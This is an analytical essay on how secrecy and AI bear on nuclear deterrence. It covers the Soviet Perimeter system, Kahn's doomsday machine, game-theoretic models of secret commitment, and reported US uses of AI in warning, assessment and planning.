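# Secrecy, Automated Retaliation and AI in Nuclear Deterrence

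## Deterrence, secrecy and the place of AI in nuclear command

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. Deterrence by denial aims to convince an attacker that the attack would fail, while deterrence by punishment aims to convince it that even a successful attack would bring terrible retaliation. Nuclear weapons deter mostly by punishment, which depends on a second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. If one country could destroy all of another's weapons at once, or kill everyone with the authority to use them, the attacked country could not retaliate and its threat to do so would not deter.

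Governments spend heavily to ensure that their weapons and commanders can survive an attack, and they keep many of these arrangements secret. Navies conceal the patrol routes of their missile submarines. The Soviet Union did not announce that it had built Perimeter, a semi-automated system for ensuring retaliation if its leaders were killed. Armed forces are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into the sensors, planning staffs and networks around nuclear weapons, so governments may also be concealing how software behaves. Whether deterrence stays stable depends on what a government hides and how well it understands its own software.

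Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear state sees an advantage in striking first in a crisis or in building up its arsenal for one. The temptation to strike first can undermine it within hours, because a government that believes an attack is coming and doubts that its weapons would survive has a reason to fire before it loses them. The pressure to build more weapons can undermine it over years, as a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate adds warheads or new delivery vehicles and its rival does the same. Reducing one pressure can increase the other. A state that adds missile submarines may behave more calmly in a crisis, since it no longer has to hurry, but still give its rival a reason to build. No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals, because New START, the last nuclear arms control agreement between the United States and Russia, expired in February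 2026, as Gebara (2026) noted in a written statement to a US House of Representatives hearing.

Suppose that in a crisis a government puts the probability that its rival is about to attack at *p*. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers damage *W*. If it strikes first, it suffers damage *S* from whatever weapons the rival has left. Leaving everything else aside, striking first looks like the smaller loss when *p* × *W* is greater than *S*, that is, when *p* exceeds *S*/*W*. If most of the rival's weapons would survive a first strike, *S* is nearly as large as *W*, and the government would have to be almost certain of an attack for striking first to make sense. If a first strike would cut the damage to a tenth of *W*, any probability above 10 percent would be enough. No leader decides by such a formula, but it separates two things that AI could change, the warning systems that inform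 the estimate of *p* and the ability to find and destroy a rival's forces, which lowers *S*.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries especially about the second effect. Shanahan argues that if AI could reliably locate mobile missile launchers or submerged submarines, a state could become less confident in its ability to retaliate, which would raise the incentive to strike pre-emptively.

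### Rules, learned models and the authority to launch

The term "artificial intelligence" covers two kinds of software that fail in different ways. In rule-based automation, programmers write explicit instructions for what the system should do when it receives a particular reading. Aircraft autopilots and the control systems of nuclear power plants work this way. They perform consistently in conditions their designers foresaw but fail when something happens that no rule covers. In machine learning, an algorithm infers patterns from a large amount of data, and its output is probabilistic. A learned model can usually handle more situations than a list of rules can, but it may fail badly in a situation unlike anything in its training data.

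Training data for nuclear warning is poor because nobody has fought a nuclear war with missiles. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller (2021) point out that real missile launches have left recorded signatures, but early-warning system failures have left very few records, so engineers would have to simulate such failures. An opponent can also tamper with training data or craft inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. Hruby and Miller cite three analysts (Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green) who expected nuclear systems to keep using rule-based software because the consequences of failure are so severe. American developers have since moved towards machine learning, at least for sensors.

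How software works is separate from what it has the power to do. A crude if-then tripwire connected to missiles could launch all of them, even though it is less sophisticated than a learned model that sorts missile tracks for an analyst and cannot launch any. An automated retaliation system, in the strict sense, can launch nuclear weapons without a further human decision once someone has switched it on; a semi-automated one still requires a final human step. Hruby and Miller rate AI tools for decision support as relatively low in risk and probably stabilising, but they advise states to avoid automated retaliatory launch altogether. These assessments differ far more because of the authority each system holds than because of its software.

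### Five steps from warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, procedures and communications through which a state orders, launches or holds back nuclear weapons. US officials call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes its central "always/never" rule, which requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan.

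Nuclear command is easier to follow as a chain of five steps: detect an attack, assess it, decide on a response, transmit the order, and execute it. The official American list, from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, groups detection with the characterisation of an attack and has separate entries for planning and for the day-to-day management of forces.

Detection relies on satellites that pick up the heat of a rocket and on radars that track it. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that US early-warning systems already do this semi-automatically and leave the interpretation to human operators. Machine learning could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also flag a sensor whose readings look abnormal, which matters because technical faults caused several past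 false alarms. Some of this work is under way. In 2024, the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, in order to reduce false tracks.

Assessment means working out from sensor data how many missiles have been launched, from where and at what targets. AI could combine data from different sources faster than a room of analysts could. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was seeking bids for such a tool. The software would fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence into alerts with confidence scores, ideally within two seconds of receiving the data and at most within five. The Pentagon has not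 yet fielded the system, and the article describes it as a tool for missile defence, not nuclear launch. Even so, a nuclear decision would start from this kind of rapid, scored assessment of incoming missiles. Agahi cautions that, however fast the system is, it is easier to establish that somebody has launched a missile than that the launch is a genuine threat, which takes political and military context.

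In the United States, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. Leaders might have days to think, or only minutes under launch on warning, where the order goes out before the incoming warheads land. At this step, AI could draft and compare options. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the American nuclear arsenal, said that AI lets his staff "accelerate decision loops". The examples in that interview are mostly logistical. Strategic Command and US Transportation Command use AI for routing and asset management, and Transportation Command also uses it to forecast weather and sea states and to produce transport options for Correll's planners. Correll said that a human stays in the loop for nuclear capabilities. The publicly known uses of AI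 at this step are therefore advisory, and many are logistical.

AI can also influence nuclear decisions indirectly. American forces used it for intelligence analysis and planning in their 2026 operations in Iran, and some of the same intelligence systems and staff tools operate alongside the nuclear ones. Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive. An analyst might use a general-purpose language model for an ordinary assessment, which might then inform a nuclear assessment without any indication that AI was used. At a minimum, he proposes an internal government rule requiring anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options to disclose it.

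Once the president decides, the order has to reach submarines, bombers and missile crews in a form they can authenticate. The United States is replacing analog equipment along this route with digital equipment, which Hays expects to be faster and more resilient but also to create new openings for cyberattack. AI could monitor the networks for intruders or redirect traffic around damaged links. In an interview for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, military technology analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say the Pentagon is still incorporating AI into cybersecurity for NC3, but that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" there to planning, intelligence and office work. Congress's policy, set out in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, is that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle that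 executing a presidential order requires positive human action.

Execution covers the launch itself and the weapon's journey to its target. Russia has the most conspicuous programme in this area. Gebara lists a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed autonomous underwater vehicle among its novel systems. Hruby and Miller explain that autonomous weapons of this general type need sensors and software that can avoid obstacles, plan a route without satellite navigation and, in the more ambitious designs, identify a target. This kind of autonomy governs how the weapon travels after somebody has released it, so the label "autonomous" does not establish who or what may release it.

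Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. Some of the evidence above is hard to reconcile with that claim. Six months earlier General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had told the Senate of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", in a statement that Hays quotes. Cybersecurity for NC3 would also ordinarily count as part of NC3. The claim is better supported if it is limited to launch authority, since Cotton and Correll both said that software would not be allowed to order a launch.

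Nearly all of this detail is American, largely because the United States publishes tenders, statutes and testimony. Much less is public about AI in Russian and Chinese warning and command. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast conversation with the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, is advertised as including an argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. This is an outside view of Russia's needs, not evidence that Russia has put machine learning into the chain. The clearest public fact about China is that Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The lack of public information from Russia and China could reflect restraint or concealment. Writing about nuclear states in general in 2021, Hruby and Miller said that AI seemed to be entering nuclear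 systems more slowly than other military fields, "or perhaps more covertly".

### What a government hides and what it cannot see

Governments can keep different facts about their nuclear forces secret. A government may hide whether a capability exists, as Israel does by neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. Or it may admit to its forces but hide where they are, as every navy with missile submarines does. A rival then knows that it would face retaliation and could not prevent it.

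A government may also keep secret its trigger condition, the event or sensor reading that would cause a system to launch or recommend launching. In public policy, this usually means leaving a red line vague. France has long declined to define the "vital interests" that its nuclear weapons protect. American wording is also vague, whether by design or not. Strategic Command exists to deter "strategic attack", which the official definition, as given in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), says covers any nuclear attack and any "significant, high-consequence non-nuclear attack" with "strategic-level effect". The definition doesn't make clear whether a cyberattack on the power grid would qualify.

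The remaining secret is whether a system is switched on. Perimeter is the usual example, since most accounts say the Soviet leadership would activate it in a crisis. A foreign analyst with complete blueprints would still not have known whether it was active on a given night.

Software makes this last kind of secret easy to keep. In a tender for threat-assessment software, the Pentagon requests one product that can support an analyst who reviews each alert, a human who only supervises, or a fully automated workflow. Foreign governments can learn from the tender that the United States wants such a tool, but not which mode an operator will select during a crisis, and that choice may leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. Rivals will guess, and Shanahan argues that the perception that a state is handing nuclear functions to AI could be destabilising, whether or not it is true.

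All of this is secrecy, which a government chooses and can end by disclosing the information. Opacity, by contrast, means that an observer cannot see how an AI system reaches its output, and with machine learning the observer may be the system's own owner. The engineers of a neural network (the most common kind of learned model) can read every number inside it, but Hruby and Miller write that it may be impossible to establish why training produced those numbers. Researchers in "explainable AI" are trying to change that. Testing also helps, but it only shows how often a model is right on the cases people thought to test, and there are few real cases in nuclear warning.

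Secrecy and opacity can occur separately. A state might keep secret a rule-based tripwire that its builders fully understand, while a publicly advertised program that classifies missile tracks might be opaque even to its manufacturer. The difference matters most when a government wants to reassure a rival. The government can reveal that a system exists, describe its trigger and even let inspectors confirm that it is switched off. If the system relies on a learned model, the government could share that too, but the rival would then have the same difficulty as the owner in predicting how the model would respond to a reading that neither has seen before.

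For nuclear deterrence to work, a rival must know enough to fear retaliation but too little to target the forces that would carry it out. A government may also want to hide whether it has a retaliation system, what triggers it, whether it is currently active, and what part AI plays in it. Which of these can it keep secret without making war more likely?

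## Whether a retaliation system the enemy does not know about can deter

A government that hides the existence of its retaliation system seems to give up the system's main benefit. The system could still punish an attacker, but it could not deter one who didn't know it existed. This objection grew out of Cold War thought experiments about weapons that could kill everyone on earth, and it is hard to answer if the secret is perfect. Few secrets are, however, and game theorists have worked out in some detail how a threat affects a rival who has only partial knowledge of it.

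### From Szilard's threat to Kahn's machine

On 26 February 1950, four scientists discussed the hydrogen bomb on American radio, before anyone had built one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed the transcript. One of them, the physicist Leo Szilard, said that a country could rig such bombs to kill everyone on earth. A hydrogen bomb releases neutrons, which make most natural elements radioactive when absorbed. A designer could add an element that would stay radioactive for years (a footnote by Szilard mentions cobalt), so that the dust would still be deadly after settling over the whole planet. Szilard estimated that killing everyone would take about 50 tons of neutrons, from some 500 tons of heavy hydrogen. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that other physicists objected that nobody knew how much prolonged radiation would kill a person or how hydrogen bombs would work.

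Szilard was interested in what a losing country could do with such a weapon. He imagined the Soviet Union, close to defeat after a ten-year war, telling the Americans "You come no farther" and threatening to kill everybody if they advanced. He thought the United States would have to stop. Harrison Brown, another of the four, asked whether any nation would really kill all people rather than accept defeat. Szilard replied that he did not know, but that either country might threaten to do it, and asked, "who will take the risk then not to take that threat seriously?"

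In this scenario, leaders make the threat openly and would still have to choose to carry it out, so retaliation is not automatic. The threat also could not work in secret. David Lilienthal, who had recently retired as chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the broadcast contained ideas "the Russians may not yet have thought of". That is a reasonable argument for keeping a weapon design secret, but a government that wanted to use Szilard's threat would have had to publicise those ideas.

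Ten years later Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, imagined a device that would retaliate without a decision by the leaders. He described it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), and Air Force Magazine reprinted the relevant passages as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). The device would cost perhaps $10 billion, and its only function would be to destroy all human life. Its builders would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer that monitored hundreds of sensors across the United States. The computer would follow a simple rule, such as setting off the device if five nuclear bombs exploded over the country.

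According to a Hudson Institute summary of the book, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He conceded that the doomsday machine maximises the probability that deterrence will work. He rejected it because deterrence can still fail, through something as ordinary as a coding error, and the machine then "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Giving leaders control of the trigger would not have satisfied him either, because he doubted that governments would spend billions to give a few individuals that kind of power over the whole world.

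Kahn also expected rivals to react badly. In one variant, which he called the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, the United States publishes a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and a well-informed computer blows up the world if it detects a violation. Kahn pointed out that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and that the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine. He wrote that many people would consider building such a device the most provocative act short of an attack.

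A third device, the Homicide Pact Machine, would automatically destroy the two countries but not everyone else. It is much closer to a real automated retaliation system, and Kahn thought it especially dangerous because some people no longer found the idea bizarre.

Kahn assumed that the enemy would know about the doomsday machine. In his account the Soviets "would then be informed" of the rules, and the machine could hardly be persuasive otherwise. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's at RAND, wrote in a passage published by WTTW that Stanley Kubrick borrowed the concept from Kahn for his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) and discussed it with him. In the film, by contrast, the Soviet leader has installed a doomsday machine but has not yet revealed it when an American commander sends out bombers without the president's authorization. A single nuclear explosion then triggers the machine.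 *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) quotes Dr. Strangelove's complaint that the "whole point of the Doomsday Machine" is lost "if you keep it a secret".

He is right about deterrence, but publicity would have solved only part of the problem. An announcement might have prompted Washington to guard its bombers more closely, but it would have deterred the rogue commander only if he had cared about the consequences. A machine that reacts to one unauthorised bomb would also have been dangerous however many people knew about it.

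Green and Long also explain why the film's rule does not apply to every military secret. A clandestine capability works much less well, or not at all, once the opponent learns of it. In the 1960s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and American leaders kept this secret because the Soviets could have made the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed it, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, summed up the Pentagon's approach in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

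The doomsday machine would work just as well if its existence were announced, so it is not clandestine in this sense. Announcing the existence of a real retaliation system would not make it less effective either, but revealing the location of its command posts or the details of its radio links would.

### Two ways to make a threat believable

Brown's question applies to nuclear retaliation in general. Once an attack has landed, retaliating saves nobody and may bring further attacks, so a rival may doubt that the survivors would do it. The economist Thomas Schelling described two ways around this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

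A state can make itself unable to back down, so that its rival no longer has to wonder whether it would want to. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a game theory paper that traces this idea to Schelling, gives the example of a player who hands the game to an agent with irreversible instructions. Kahn's computer is an agent of this kind.

A state can also make what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. It creates a risk that events will get out of hand, whatever anyone then wants, instead of promising to do something suicidal. If a man in a rowing boat says he will drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, nobody believes him. But if he starts rocking the boat, he could capsize it by accident, so the companion has reason to worry. Putting nuclear forces on alert during a crisis, or giving lower commanders authority to launch, creates a similar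 risk. Szilard's answer to Brown relied on the same idea, that a small chance of an unlimited loss may be enough to deter.

An automated retaliation system could deter in two ways. If it is permanently on and certain to work, its owner no longer has a choice about whether to retaliate. If nobody outside knows whether it is on or would work, retaliation is left partly to chance. In both cases, the system can deter a rival only if the rival perceives the danger.

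The mathematics of commitment also requires the other side to know about the commitment. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) analyzes games in which one player commits to a set of probabilities instead of a definite action, and the other player sees those probabilities and responds. Except in games with exact ties in the payoffs, the committed player does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game in which both move at once. An uncertain threat can therefore be useful if the other side knows the odds.

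### How much suspicion is enough

A small example makes it possible to measure how much a rival has to know. Suppose that a first strike gains the attacker 10 if nobody retaliates and costs it 100 if somebody does, while not attacking is worth 0. If *q* is the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, it expects attacking to be worth

10 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q* = 10 − 110*q*.

This is positive when *q* is below 1 in 11, or 9.1 percent. Suppose also that, without automation, the attacker expects to kill or cut off nearly everyone who could order retaliation, and puts *q* at 5 percent. It therefore attacks. An automated system that the attacker knows about raises *q* to 90 percent and deters the attack. This assumes that an announcement would shift beliefs that far, a question researchers have put to survey respondents. If the system is completely secret, the attacker still puts *q*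 at 5 percent and attacks, even though retaliation is now almost certain.

Now let the attacker suspect a system without being sure. If it gives the suspicion a probability *s*, then

*q* = 0.05 × (1 − *s*) + 0.90 × *s* = 0.05 + 0.85*s*,

which reaches 1 in 11 when *s* is about 4.8 percent.

| What the attacker believes | Chance of retaliation it expects | What it expects from attacking | What it does |
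|---|---|---|---|
| There is no automated system, and there is none | 5% | +4.5 | Attacks |
| There is an automated system | 90% | −89 | Holds back |
| There is no automated system, but a secret one exists | 5% (really 90%) | +4.5 (really −89) | Attacks |
| There is a 4.8% chance of a system | 9.1% | About 0 | Undecided |
| There is a 10% chance of a system | 13.5% | −4.9 | Holds back |

Dr. Strangelove's rule holds for a retaliation system that nobody suspects, which cannot deter an attack and makes the aftermath far worse. But a system can deter an attacker who does not know about it. In this example, the attacker only has to think there is about a 1 in 21 chance that the system exists.

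That figure is low because the attacker in the example has little to gain. If an unanswered strike were worth 50 instead of 10, the attacker would have to put the chance of a system at one in three before it held back. Fear of being attacked raises the threshold more. Not attacking is worth 0 only if the attacker expects peace to continue. If it believes its rival may be about to strike, and values waiting at −50, it will attack unless *q* exceeds about 55 percent, which requires it to put the chance of a system at 58 percent. A vague rumour might therefore be enough to restrain a calm government but not a frightened one in a crisis, when restraint matters most.

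### When a rival's intelligence is imperfect

The example assumes that the attacker already suspects the system exists. A game-theoretic analysis also covers where that suspicion comes from, because the attacker can reason about whether the defender would have built the system.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of committing first disappears if the other player observes the commitment with even slight noise. To see why in the nuclear case, suppose the defender loses 50 if attacked, whether or not it retaliates, and loses 1 by building an automated system, counting both money and the risk of accidents. If the attacker can see perfectly whether the system exists, the defender builds it and loses 1 instead of 50.

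Suppose that the attacker's intelligence reports are right 99 percent of the time, and that both sides expect the defender to build. The attacker will treat a report of "no system" as one of the rare mistakes and hold back anyway. The defender could then skip the system, save its cost of 1, and still avoid attack. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change on its own, so building for certain cannot be part of one. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, the defender does not build and the attacker strikes whatever its spies report.

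This result is strange because reports that are right 99 percent of the time have no effect. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players act with certain probabilities. When reports are rarely wrong, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the nuclear example, the defender builds with a probability of 83 percent. The attacker holds back if its spies report a system, and attacks one time in 49 if they report none. The defender then expects to lose about 1.01, almost the same as with perfect observation. If the reports are right 99.9 percent of the time, the probability of building rises to 98 percent.

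Governments do not decide at random whether to build a nuclear command system, so the 83 percent makes more sense as a measure of how strongly the attacker suspects that the defender has decided to build one.

This equilibrium can exist even with poor intelligence. If the reports are right only 60 percent of the time, the defender builds with a probability of 7 percent and the attacker strikes after a tenth of "no system" reports. Below 51 percent accuracy, the equilibrium disappears, because building no longer reduces the chance of attack by enough to justify its cost. These figures offer little reassurance, because after a "no system" report the attacker gains as much from striking as from waiting, yet the equilibrium depends on it waiting nine times out of ten. The same game also has a bad mixed equilibrium in which, with 99 percent accuracy, the defender builds about one time in 2,000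 and the attacker nearly always strikes. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium two governments would end up in. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) gives a more general but similarly limited result. In nearly all games with this structure, at least one outcome of the noiseless game has close counterparts when there is a little noise.

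*Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested Bagwell's argument in the laboratory, using four versions of a game like his and varying the quality of the signal. It found no support for his prediction among experienced players. Laboratory players are not heads of government, but the finding suggests that people do not ignore a reasonably good signal merely because equilibrium reasoning allows them to.

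The cost of observation can have the same effect as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that, in many standard games, making the second player pay even a small cost to observe the first player's move gives both the payoffs they would get if observation were impossible. A government that is already sure what system its rival has will not pay to check, and a rival that expects no check has no reason to build one. The result assumes fully rational players, and allowing them to make mistakes restores the value of commitment. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests when the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second player choose how precise a signal to buy and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

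The debate therefore leaves considerable room for a secret system to deter if the secret leaks, but almost none if it does not. If the attacker's reports contain no information about whether the system exists, the attacker's decision cannot depend on whether the defender has built it, and a defender that wants the system only as a deterrent gains nothing by building it. An attacker who works this out will conclude that there is no system, unless the defender might have had another motive for building one. To be deterred in the example, the attacker must think there is at least a 4.8 percent chance that the defender has built a system for such a motive.

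Software makes this extreme case more realistic. Building Kahn's doomsday machine would have required digging a very deep hole, which others might have noticed. But a rival's intelligence about which mode a threat-assessment program is running in could be little better than guesswork.

### Agents with secret instructions

An automated retaliation system acts for a government that can no longer act, so economic research on delegation is also relevant. This research usually considers a firm that hires a manager, or a seller who hires a lawyer. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that when everyone can read the agents' contracts, players can make any Pareto optimal outcome (one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse) the unique equilibrium of the delegation game.

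Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that a contract with an agent cannot serve as a commitment if outsiders cannot see it, in the sense that the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same with or without the agent. This holds only if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and that the agent and the employer have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought that these conditions typically fail. When they do, a contract written only to motivate the agent or to share risk may also commit the agent to behaving in a certain way towards outsiders.

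The nuclear counterpart would be a state that automates retaliation for its own reasons rather than to impress anyone. Its leaders might want to be sure that a launch order would get through, or to avoid having to decide in ten minutes whether to give one. A rival that knows enough about those leaders could work out that they probably have such a system. Historians have attributed such motives to the Soviet leadership.

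*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) examines a case between full disclosure and full secrecy, in which outsiders can see that somebody has hired an agent but cannot read the contract. In its example, a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives the proposer $1 and the responder $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept the low offer, because $1 is better than nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

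Now the responder can pay for an agent. A tough contract rewards the agent only for refusing low offers and accepting high ones, while a weak contract rewards the agent for accepting anything. A proposer who can read a tough contract does better to make the high offer. A proposer who cannot read the contract will make the high offer only if they think the chance that it is tough is at least four in five. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the hiring itself makes the proposer this confident, because an agent costs money and a responder who meant to accept low offers could have done so without one. They also prove, for a wide class of games and with some restrictions on what players may believe after a surprise, that a player who stands to gain from delegation will delegate if it is cheap enough.

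A government could use the same logic by revealing that it has an automated system and keeping the trigger condition secret. The rival would conclude that the machine is tougher than the generals, since there would be little reason to pay for one that behaves exactly as they would. The inference is weaker for nuclear command than for bargaining, because governments also buy computers for their command posts for innocent reasons, such as carrying messages faster or replacing worn-out equipment. A rival that saw the construction work might be unable to tell an automated launcher from an improved telephone exchange.

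Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also found situations in which delegation helps even though outsiders do not observe it. The benefit depends on how likely outsiders are to find out, whether the players meet repeatedly, and whether the principal gives the agent instructions or incentives. A launch program and an officer with predelegated authority both have instructions, but the officer's family, career and personal views could affect whether the officer obeys, so a rival who learned the officer's orders would still not be sure of the response.

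### Which assumptions fit nuclear states

These models were not written for nuclear war, and their assumptions fit it unevenly.

Koçkesen and Ok assume that the employer and the agent cannot renegotiate once the game has begun. A retaliation system with an off switch violates this assumption in a crisis, because leaders can still change their minds and the rival knows it. But if the first strike kills the leaders, nobody is left to renegotiate, and the assumption fits fairly well. Automation is therefore most believable as a commitment when an attack destroys the state's leadership, which is also the situation for which a state would most plausibly want it.

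Nuclear rivals often do not know what the other side wants, although the models mostly assume that they do. This ignorance helps a secret system to deter. Bagwell's reasoning requires the attacker to be sure that the defender would avoid an expense that brings no benefit. An attacker who thinks that the defender's leaders might be vengeful, or frightened of being killed in their bunkers, cannot be sure of that.

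*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that models of guards and attackers usually assume the attacker has watched the guards many times and learned how often they take each action. That assumption fits nuclear deterrence badly. The paper also covers cases where the attacker can observe only some aspects of the defender's behaviour, which is closer to the nuclear situation. A rival can watch submarine patrols, alert exercises and missile tests for decades, but it has never seen anyone retaliate for a nuclear first strike, so it has no record from which to estimate *q*.

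The noise in Bagwell's model is also random, with nobody tampering with the reports. Governments do tamper with reports, which matters a great deal for a form of deterrence that depends on suspicion.

### Suspicion can be manufactured

If suspecting a 4.8 percent chance that the system exists is enough to deter an enemy, a government may be tempted to encourage that suspicion without building the system. Such a bluff would also avoid the risk of the system starting a war by accident.

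The bluff works less well the more often the rival thinks states bluff. Suppose the rival starts with a 2 percent suspicion that the defender has an automated system, too low to deter it in the example above. The defender then hints that it has one. A defender with a system would always drop the hint, and one without would drop it with probability *b*. By Bayes' rule, the rival's suspicion after the hint is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98*b*), which stays above the 4.8 percent needed to deter it as long as *b* is below about 40 percent. At that limit, roughly 95 percent of such hints would be false, and the rival would still be just on the edge of holding back. If every state without a system would also drop the hint, it would carry no information, and the rival's suspicion would remain at 2 percent.

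Green and Long expect rivals to disbelieve claims made without evidence, as the American general does in *Dr. Strangelove* when he calls the machine "an obvious commie trick". They suggest that a state can do better by showing what a capability does while concealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective and, according to an architect of the deception, fed it misleading information about the technology. The CIA reported in 1988 that it had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Green and Long say only that the episode may have strengthened deterrence. A retaliation system would also be harder to demonstrate than a stealth aircraft, which a government can fly past a radar. The government can test the system's rockets and radios, but it cannot show that the system would launch after a real attack with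 nobody left to give the order.

Suspicion of a hidden retaliation system can also deter only if it reaches the leader who decides whether to strike. According to Green and Long, the US government divides up its most secret programmes so strictly that very few officials have a full picture of either American or foreign clandestine capabilities, and those few are busy. An intelligence analyst could put the chance that an enemy has a hidden retaliation system at 30 percent while the president considering a strike has never heard of the possibility. In the country that has the system, diplomats who do not know about it cannot hint at it.

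A successful bluff can still leave the bluffing state worse off. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to answer an American doomsday machine by building its own, and a rival that believes in an imaginary system has the same reason to respond. The rival could automate its own retaliation, or look for ways to destroy the command posts it thinks control the other side's. If it automated, the bluffing state would face a real system and have to decide whether to build the one it had pretended to have.

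## What the Soviet Union hid with Perimeter, and other secret Cold War launch arrangements

Soviet leaders built Perimeter to guarantee nuclear retaliation but did not tell the United States about it. David Hoffman, a former Moscow bureau chief of the Washington Post who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the period, told Daily Kos (2009) that Americans did not know about Perimeter until after the Soviet Union collapsed. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, whose 2009 article in Wired made the system widely known, found that senior US officials and even Soviet arms negotiators had never heard of it. A system cannot deter an adversary that does not suspect it exists, so either Soviet leaders made a serious mistake or they wanted Perimeter for something other than deterring the United States.

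Most of the detail about Perimeter comes from a handful of people. The most important is Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications expert who worked on the system in 1984, in the final phase of its development, and later described it to Western writers. Several other officers and missile designers talked to American interviewers in the early 1990s, but they contradicted one another.

### From the switch to the command missiles

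If Soviet leaders feared that an attack was under way, a high official would begin the sequence by switching the system on. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Hoffman's book, which calls this step the "permission sanction". Meanwhile, duty officers would hurry to their posts in hardened concrete globes deep underground.

Once switched on, the system monitored instruments for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as seismic shock, flashes of light, radiation and changes in air pressure. If the instruments registered a strike, the system checked whether the communication lines to the General Staff, the Soviet military high command, still worked. In the version Yarynich gave Thompson, if the lines worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed with no further signs of attack, the system would shut down on the assumption that somebody with proper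 authority was still alive. If the lines were dead, authority to launch passed to the officers in the bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

Hoffman describes the same logic as a checklist for the officers, who had to confirm that the switch was on, that all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. In Yarynich's version, equipment does this checking instead of the officers, and then transfers authority.

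The officers would then fire command missiles, which would fly across the country and use powerful radio transmitters to broadcast launch orders to the intercontinental missiles below. Missilery.info, a reference site on Soviet rocketry, traces the project to a government decree of 30 August 1974 that assigned the command missile to the Yuzhnoye design bureau. Test flights began in 1979. According to Thompson's article, as summarized in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system came online in 1985.

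Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, wrote in the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that missiles would respond to Perimeter's broadcast launch order "in automatic mode". *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a Russian Defense Policy blog page that collects and translates such reports, summarises his article. If he is right, the crews who normally turned keys to launch their missiles would have had no part in the launch. Perimeter would then have automated the transmission and execution of the order more thoroughly than the decision to give it.

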